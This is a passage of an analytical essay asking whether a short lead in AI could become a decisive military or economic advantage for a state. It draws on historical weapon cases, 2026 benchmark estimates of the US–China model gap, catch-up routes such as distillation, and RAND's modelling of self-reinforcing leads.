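Germany gained the most from its lead because it used that lead in war. Britain in 1906 and the United States in 1970 mainly held their new weapons in reserve, and their rivals used the time to build the same weapons. Using a lead is not always wise. An American preventive war would have used the atomic monopoly more fully than Truman did, but it would probably have left the United States and its allies worse off.

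A state that does not want to fight can still gain from a threat if its rival believes it. The American atomic threat was most believable in a war over Western Europe, because American plans for such a war depended on the bomb and Soviet intelligence had a good idea of what was in them. It was much less believable as a way to change how the Soviet Union governed Poland, because few people thought the United States would start an atomic war over that. MIRVs added little to American threats of any kind, because the Soviet Union already had hundreds of missiles to retaliate with.

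Gains were more likely to last after a rival caught up if they depended on more than the weapon. In the spring of 1949, while the United States still had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, Western governments founded NATO and West Germany. Both outlasted the monopoly by decades because their members wanted them and the United States kept troops in Europe. If the bomb made Stalin more careful, it gave these governments some of the time they needed. The German occupation of France, by contrast, depended entirely on Germany staying stronger than all its enemies combined, and each new conquest added to their number.

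Step 3 therefore needs more than a long enough lead. Leads of three to four years produced a conquest in one case and very little in others, depending on what the leading state could do with them. A government that expects to be ahead in AI for a year or two would have to say what it plans to do in that time and why the result would last once its rivals had similar systems.

### The trouble with famous cases

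Famous cases are a biased sample because historians are more likely to write about a new weapon if it changed something. Suppose 100 states each field a weapon first, and 10 of them gain a lot from it. If historians write about eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, then eight of the 17 recorded cases, or 47 percent, are successes, although the true rate is 10 percent.

Poison gas is one of the cases in which fielding a weapon first gained little. Germany launched the first large chlorine attack in 1915. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* attributes Germany's interest in chemical weapons partly to fear of what France was developing, and concludes that the result was more suffering on both sides without a significant advantage for either. Generalizing from the fall of France alone would therefore greatly overstate what a state is likely to gain by fielding the next weapon first.

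Bias can run the other way too, because a rival that quietly gives up a plan for fear of a new weapon may leave no crisis for historians to study. Much of the case for Soviet restraint concerns attacks that never happened, and researchers can only infer why. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns more generally that good historians embrace context and uncertainty, which disappoints policymakers who want direct lessons. The four cases here can show that a lead of a few years is sometimes worth a great deal and sometimes almost nothing, but not how often each is true.

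In each of these cases, the leader also faced other industrial powers that could build the same weapon once they decided to, which makes leads look short. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes a much longer lead. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. The essay compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank, which would make industrialisation the closer precedent. But the European lead grew over decades and across whole economies, and no country gained it by fielding one machine a few years early.

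## How far ahead the leader in AI is and how rivals catch up

Most estimates that cover a wide range of tasks put the best Chinese AI models of 2026 about half a year behind the best American ones. That is a much shorter lead than Britain had with the Dreadnought or the United States had with the atomic bomb. But a rival also needs weapons and military units that make good use of the model, and an economy that turns it into output, and these may take much longer to develop.

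### Why some innovations are hard to copy

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to explain why some military innovations spread within a few years and others hardly spread at all. According to his adoption-capacity theory, a state must be able to afford the new equipment, and its armed forces must be able to change how they work. Money is less of an obstacle if each piece of equipment is cheap, or if civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Change is easier for forces that experiment a lot and do not define themselves by one way of fighting. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies have ever operated large ones. In 1940, France had plenty of tanks but had been slower than Germany to reorganise its forces around them.

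Horowitz's theory implies that different parts of military AI will spread at different speeds. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but using one is fairly cheap because civilian customers pay for most of the model's development. In a 2018 article, Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if armed forces could use algorithms close to civilian ones, and more slowly if they needed their own. Which forces benefit would then depend on organisational change. For example, a commander who receives a plan in ten minutes gains little if five offices still take two days to approve it.

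Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are more doubtful about copying. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become too complex for a follower to catch up easily by letting the leader make the mistakes and then imitating the result. Germany built its own dreadnoughts within a few years of seeing Britain's. But China's J-20 fighter entered service about twelve years after the American F-22, even though China had foreign suppliers and cyber espionage to help it match the F-22, and its engineers struggled with the engines. Much of the necessary knowledge comes from the experience of teams that have built similar machines, and stolen plans do not include it.

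AI models fit this account badly, because a model is a file and a copy works as well as the original. The chips that run the models fit it much better, because making them takes machines and experience that Chinese companies have spent years trying to acquire. A complete AI weapon would probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a swarm of drones that can share targets while an enemy jams their radios depends on sensors, airframes and communications as well as software, so a rival might copy the swarm's AI model long before it could copy the whole swarm.

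In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which raise productivity in many industries over several decades. He argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely across its economy gains the most, even if another country leads in inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, the United States pulled ahead of Britain partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought new machinery into one industry after another.

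If Ding is right, a six-month lead in frontier models matters little by itself, and governments should watch how many firms and engineers can put AI to use. In earlier research, he found that China was weaker at spreading new technology than at producing it. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, gives some evidence to the contrary. Most Chinese developers publish their models and charge far less than their foreign competitors, so more people adopt the models, which helps the developers improve them. By March 2026, users had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. This count shows that programmers use Qwen widely, but it doesn't measure how much Chinese factories produce with it.

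Cheap models can also strengthen a rival's economy. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test in which several models built the same online coffee shop. The job cost $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models that run on local servers. One San Francisco start-up cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model for most of its work. In Ding's terms, the United States gains from this too, because American firms become more productive.

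### How AI developers catch up

Much of China's progress in AI depends on following the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow. It compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to escape the wind. By these estimates, following cuts the American lead by about half.

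The easiest way for rivals to catch up is to use published methods. American researchers describe promising techniques in papers and blog posts, and others spread from San Francisco through gossip. Even when a developer keeps its method secret, its success helps rivals if it reveals which approach works. Suppose a developer has four ideas, only one of which works, and testing each takes 10 units of computing power. The leader needs 25 units on average to find the right one, while a follower that knows which one worked needs only 10.

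Open-weight models let anyone start from a finished product. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Once a developer publishes them, any company or army can download the model, modify it and run it in private, and the developer cannot take it back. The most capable American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developers' systems, while the strongest open-weight models now mostly come from China. So open weights currently help the rest of the world catch up with China more than they help China catch up with the United States.

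Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They send the better model many questions and train their own model to imitate its answers. They can also have the better model grade their own model's work. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly traced such efforts to Chinese companies, but that nobody knows how much they help. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026). American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users.

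Distillation may leave gaps in what the follower learns. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises this as a possible reason Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks. If American models refuse to write attack code for the public, a company that trains its model on their answers may get few examples of good attack code.

A rival that stole the weights of a closed model would get all its abilities at once, but would still need chips to run it. The rival also wouldn't have the team building the next model, so the stolen one would fall out of date as the leader's models improved. Theft could therefore temporarily remove the leader's advantage, possibly at a critical moment.

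People carry the practical knowledge that Gilli and Gilli consider so hard to copy. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and more and more of them stay there to work. Researchers who return from American companies may also know which experiments failed, information that companies seldom publish.

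Chips are China's main weakness. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Segal's figures for May 2025 implied a ratio of five to one, but the two estimates may not count the same things, so they don't show that the ratio has tripled. China can be far behind in chips but only half a year behind in models partly because each improvement takes several times more computing power than the last. If each improvement takes four times as much, a 16-to-one advantage amounts to only two improvements.

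Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on such rentals. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases as a result, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips.

A follower can distill or steal only models that the leader has already made. Doing so can bring the follower close to the leader, but it would need its own researchers and chips to get ahead.

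### The measurements of 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Its threshold for a significant difference was lenient, and if it had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5. By the stricter standard, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

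A follower's lag also grows between releases. Suppose it releases a model every three months, and each is four months behind the leader when it comes out. Its lag then rises from four months to seven before each new release and averages five and a half. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a smaller gap than averaging over every day.

Epoch measured the gap between open and closed models, which is not the same as the gap between China and the United States. OpenAI and Google have published open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its strong models closed. The two gaps are similar now because most of the best open models are Chinese. They would diverge if a Chinese company kept a much better model to itself, or if an American company published its best one.

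*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tests two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, only on attacking computer systems. On 70 short tasks, they did about as well as the best closed models released four and five months before them. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer of these tests.

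AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so open models gained ground on this skill. But they did not gain ground overall, since Epoch found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than the four months it found for 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyberattacks, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results made the model look only about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On problems based on a public mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language,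 DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can more easily tune a model to do well on tests they have seen than on secret ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. At cyberattacks, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

The strongest challenge to an American lead came a week later, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, after earlier estimates had put China six to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in the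 software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

scaling01 shows how much the choice of index matters for Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives much of its weight to coding and to work by AI agents, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary estimate of its score on Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

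These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A government that is ahead may care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader gains 20 points a year, the follower gains 10, and the gap is 8 points. The leader was at the follower's current level about five months ago, but the follower will need almost ten months to reach the leader's. Assuming that past trends continue, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about 11 months after its release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

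| Measurement | What it compares | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models and the best closed ones | Broad | 4 (6 on a stricter standard) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | Broad; cyber | About 6; about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed ones | Cyber only | 4–7 |
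| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Broad, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | The best Chinese and American models | Dozens of tests | 6.5 |

Estimates of the gap could be too low or too high. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Epoch adds that leading American companies do not always release their best models, so outsiders may underestimate how far ahead those companies are. On the other hand, outside companies sometimes run Chinese models badly, which lowers their test scores, and AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models it tested.

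More recent evidence suggests that the gap is no longer shrinking. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch found GLM-5.3 to be six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The trade publication itself expects the gap to reach as much as nine months if Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and distillation, but Chinese developers could respond with better methods or more domestic chips.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Abiri cites a fall from 9 to 2 percent over thirteen months. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. But in November, Tom's Hardware quoted Artificial Analysis scores of 47 for the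 best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one, a gap of 28 percent.

Some of this change may be real, but the percentages come from different scales, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. A percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch's gap of 8 points is about 5 percent of a score of 158. If Epoch added 100 to every model's score, the same gap would be about 3 percent, but the open models would still be four months behind.

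### Turning months into a ratio

A lag in months can be turned into a ratio of capability if capability doubles at a steady rate:

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The usual measure of capability here is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. scaling01 puts the recent doubling time of this length at about four months for software work. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

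| Lag | Ratio if capability doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 11 months | 6.7 | 3.0 |

Suppose the leader's best model can handle 16-hour tasks and capability doubles every four months. A rival four months behind can then handle eight-hour tasks, and a rival seven months behind can handle tasks of just under five hours. If progress speeds up, the same lag produces a larger ratio between their capabilities. If capability doubled every two months, a rival four months behind could handle only four-hour tasks, a quarter the length of the leader's.

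The same gap produces different ratios depending on whether it is measured in odds of success or in task length. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scores 800. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance at some task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. In task length, DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag amounts to a factor of four, if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months.

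Neither measures military power, either. Putting a ratio of two into Hirshleifer's ratio form, with m = 4, would give the leader a 94 percent chance of winning a war, but this assumes that military strength depends only on completing software tasks. Forces also need missiles, fuel, sensors and trained people, and AI speeds up only some of their work. Suppose it takes 60 minutes to find and hit a target, with 15 of them spent on analysis that a model can do. A model that does the analysis twice as fast cuts the total to 52.5 minutes, so the force can strike 14 percent more often, and even instant analysis would raise the rate by only a third.

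A small difference between models can also matter a lot when a task has a threshold. In the Chrome test, the most valuable step was for a model to run its own code, which let it take control of the target. One model did this 20 times and another never did, though the test covered only 41 flaws. Cyberattacks are probably the part of warfare where a lead in models comes closest to a military lead, because software carries out most of the attack. But AISI's simulated networks had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond.

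The number of copies of a model that an attacker can run also matters. One run through AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs of the weaker model for the price of one run of the stronger. The extra runs would help if the weaker model sometimes succeeded, but not if it always got stuck at the same step. China's shortage of chips would also limit how many copies it could run at once.

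### What the two armed forces have fielded

There is much less evidence about military use of AI than about the models themselves, partly because armed forces keep their best capabilities secret. The United States military uses some AI widely. Its Maven Smart System combines information from many sensors to help staff find and choose targets. The system had more than 20,000 users by the spring of 2025, and that May the Pentagon raised the limit on the contract to almost $1.3 billion. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gave its staff access to a version of Google's Gemini.

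Other American efforts went more slowly. The Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for supplying new models suggests that the normal delay was much longer. Officials can meet that deadline by giving people accounts, but changing how a headquarters plans a campaign takes longer. Horowitz's theory implies that most of the military benefit would come from such changes.

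China's armed forces are buying AI from many suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms company Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that uses DeepSeek's model and can carry out support missions by itself. China displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at its military parade in September 2025.

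None of this shows how many Chinese units can use such systems well. A contract may produce nothing useful, and a vehicle on display may be a prototype. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that many claims about Chinese AI mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. The same caution applies to American claims, since an account on GenAI.mil doesn't make a soldier more effective. China's forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little evidence of how they would use AI in combat. American forces have fought more recently, but not against an opponent with comparable AI.

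The evidence therefore doesn't support any estimate of a military AI lead in months. But differences in how quickly militaries field new models could enlarge or reverse a lead in developing them. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If American units receive a new model 18 months after its release and Chinese units receive theirs after six, American units are using technology 18 months behind the frontier and Chinese units are 13 months behind it. China would then be five months ahead in the field. If the United States cut its delay to one month, it would be 12 months ahead, even without developing models any faster.

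## Whether an AI lead can grow by itself

American developers lead Chinese ones by about half a year, which gives step 3 little support if rivals can keep catching up. Supporters of a race often reply that rivals will soon be unable to catch up, because once AI systems can do AI research, the country with the best models will improve them fastest and its lead of a few months will keep growing. Economists quantified this idea in 2026, and their results depend heavily on the strength of a few feedback loops.

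### Decisive advantages and large leads

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority large enough to let one actor "achieve complete world domination". The United States did not meet this standard even when it was the only country with atomic bombs, since its planners expected to lose continental Europe in a war with the Soviet Union.

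Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, proposes an economic counterpart. A country has a decisive economic advantage if its early lead in AI reinforces itself, widening the gap in productivity and income until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing and whether the follower can stop it, not on how large the gap is today.

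Suppose country A earns ten times as much from AI as country B, but A's AI income grows by 5 percent a year and B's by 50 percent. B catches up in about six and a half years, so A had a large first-mover advantage but not a decisive one. Now suppose A starts only 10 percent ahead, but its AI income grows by 50 percent a year and B's by 5 percent. After six and a half years, A earns about 11 times as much as B. If B had no way to raise its own growth or slow A's, A had a decisive economic advantage from the start, even though it was only slightly ahead.

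A country can have either kind of decisive advantage without the other. A country with a hundred times its rival's income might still be unable to conquer it if the rival had nuclear missiles on submarines. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance. He thinks that would depend on institutions, deterrence and governments' choices.

### How AI research could feed on itself

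Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) collect statements of what they call the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its supporters expect AI systems eventually to do most or all AI research, so that the pace of progress depends on how good the best available AI is. They think whoever reaches this point first will then move faster than everyone else and keep widening the gap. AI might also ease shortages of chips or electricity, for example by designing better chips. Aschenbrenner thought that in a rapid "intelligence explosion" of this kind, a lead of only months could be decisive. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind so far, but it is too early to say that the prediction has failed.

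Faster progress widens the capability gap that a lead of a given length produces, but it doesn't by itself lengthen the lead. If China stayed six months behind while capability doubled every month instead of every four, the best American models would be 64 times as capable as the best Chinese ones instead of 2.8 times. But China would still reach any given level six months after the United States did. For the lead to become decisive, the United States would have to do something irreversible in those six months, or China would have to be unable to speed up in the same way, perhaps because it had too few chips to run large numbers of AI researchers.

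Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate how strong the loop is. Better algorithms let a developer build a better model with the same computing power, and that model then helps its researchers find further improvements. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would be strong enough to overcome this, so that progress speeds up even if the developer adds no more people or chips.

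They calibrate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling a developer's algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling the effort triples the efficiency. The loop then sustains itself if a model that scores 7 points higher roughly triples research effort again, which is about 15 percent more research productivity for each point.

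Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with how much AI has raised researchers' productivity since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, 7 extra points would raise research effort by about 85 percent instead of tripling it, and each round of improvement would add less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening.

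The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so it may understate how strong the loop is now. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, the gain would be 19 percent a point, above the threshold. But the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Technical workers in another survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain over the last 8 points would again be 9 percent a point. Research also speeds up less than the engineers' own work does, because experiments need chips as well as people.

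METR (2026), a research note by two of the paper's nine authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The paper is therefore better evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026 than that one is far away.

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

AI developers now use their own models heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people wrote all the company's code in 2021, pasted in short snippets from chatbots by 2023, and had agents writing whole files by 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed Claude Code. Each engineer now adds about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because an agent can write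 ten lines where a person would have written one.

Spending is harder to inflate. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of how much the company's median researcher spends per day on coding agents. The figure rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the loop may have strengthened since Anthropic surveyed its engineers.

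OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1 percent or less. These figures suggest that researchers think the agents are worth the computing power they use, but they don't measure how much the agents speed up improvements to the models.

Tests of research ability have had mixed results. In April 2026, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's decisions with those its researchers had made in their work, and the model's were better 64 percent of the time. The figure for Claude models from 2025 was 50 percent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems, but usually fail at complex debugging.

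METR ran a more direct test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it stressed that this figure is very uncertain. It then gave six AI models the same task and a budget of up to $10,000 each, which at that rate would pay for a gain of about 4 percent by people. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest by then.

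*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests why agents might contribute a lot at first and then stall, comparing an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but gets only the low-hanging ones. Progress can also stall because AI improves only one part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the computing power needed falls to 55 percent of what it was, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process can't make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally unless the other process improves too.

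Computing power may also limit the loop. Epoch estimated that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI systems propose ten times as many ideas but the company can test only twice as many, progress won't be ten times as fast. This limit would weaken an intelligence explosion, but it could help the United States stay ahead, since it has far more chips than China.

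Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad progress. AI may improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at work whose success is harder to measure. A country could then pull far ahead in software and mathematics while gaining much less in factory output or military planning. Cyberattacks are more like the work that would benefit early.

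In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance and the median forecaster 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That is a different event from the one METR asked about, and even fully automating research wouldn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration if new ideas became hard enough to find.

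### RAND's model of a growing lead

A lead could also grow without AI that improves itself, because money from AI can pay for more AI. Sytsma models a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them:

- the technology gap, x, in how good their AI is
- the deployment gap, z, in how widely their economies use it
- the hardware gap, h, in the chips, data centres and energy they have to run it.

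He measures all three in logarithms. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Once the leader's initial head start has worn off, and as long as there is enough hardware for all the AI that each side wants to use, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = λz × z + ρ × x

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. When λ is negative, the gap shrinks as rivals copy and catch up. At −0.14, for example, it halves every five years. When λx is positive, the AI gap grows because better AI speeds up further AI progress, as in an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it widely and learning from the results, and ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use.

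Hardware "binds" when a country wants to use more AI than it has chips to run. Its actual use then depends on h, so h replaces z in the first equation. The hardware gap changes as follows:

change in h = λh × h + μ × income gap

μ measures how much extra hardware results from extra income. If investment responds quickly to profits, the income gap is x + z when hardware is plentiful ("slack") and x + h when hardware is the limiting constraint.

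Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario shows how the loops work, with all three λs at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. Suppose the technology gap, x, is 1 and hardware is not a constraint. Better technology adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap, which also shrinks by 15 percent each year, so the deployment gap settles at about 2.67. Wider use then adds 0.2 × 2.67, or about 0.53 a year, to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.15, so the lead grows.

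Now suppose hardware limits progress. The hardware gap, h, gains 0.05 × (1 + h) a year and loses 0.15 × h, so it settles at 0.5. A hardware gap of that size adds only 0.10 a year to the technology gap, less than the 0.15 that copying removes, so the lead shrinks.

The general conditions follow from the same reasoning. If no gap reinforces itself, a lead grows with slack hardware when

βρ > λxλz

and with binding hardware when

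βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In both conditions, the left side is the strength of the loop and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gap. The table applies them to the stable gap and two of Sytsma's other scenarios. In the "scaling wall", rivals catch up quickly and the loops are weak. In the "development flywheel", rivals also catch up quickly, but wide use improves AI a great deal and better AI spreads fast.

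| Scenario | Slack hardware | Binding hardware | What happens to the gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Halves every 3 to 4 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Doubles every year, or every 4.5 years if hardware binds |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Doubles every 5 years, or halves every 32 years if hardware binds |

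The gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two sides. With slack hardware, a flywheel leader whose AI was twice as good as its rival's would have AI about 4 times as good after a year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. These numbers result partly from assuming that rivals catch up at the same proportional rate however far behind they are. Sytsma notes that if rivals tried harder as they fell further behind, fewer leads would grow, and the leads that did grow would level off at a very large gap.

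In the stable-gap scenario, only a shortage of hardware keeps the lead from growing. Even then, the lead shrinks so slowly that the follower would need decades to catch up. Building more data centres might upset this balance. If the leader put enough of its income into hardware to raise μ from 0.05 to 0.065, its lead would grow even while hardware remained the limiting factor. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, because a richer country can keep buying chips faster than its rival.

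His range for μ is meant to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of national output. Global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4 percent of world output, although a leading country could spend a larger share. The hardware moat in this example therefore needs far more investment than the whole world was making.

### What the simulations found

Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed both sides for 20 years. In about 20 percent of runs, the lead would eventually fade, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start.

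A longer head start made growing leads larger. When investment responded quickly, 46 percent of runs with a 3-month head start reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, compared with 62 percent of runs with a 24-month head start. In this model, a few more months of lead give the leader a larger gap to build on if the loops are already strong enough to make the lead grow, but rivals still catch up if the loops are too weak.

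In runs where the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold gap, it was often small, with the leader having on average only about 30 percent more income after 20 years. "Diverging" in Sytsma's results can therefore mean a gap growing too slowly to matter for a generation.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a self-reinforcing technology gap, meaning a positive λx. The other 82 did not, and 80 of those relied on reinvestment in hardware. Sytsma's shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

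These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so none of them is a probability. He drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, which by itself made the technology gap self-reinforcing in about five out of eight runs, and every such run diverges in his model. If only a quarter of the runs had a self-reinforcing technology gap and everything else stayed the same, the share in which the lead fades would double to roughly 42 percent, and the share reaching a hundredfold gap would fall from 51 to about 24 percent.

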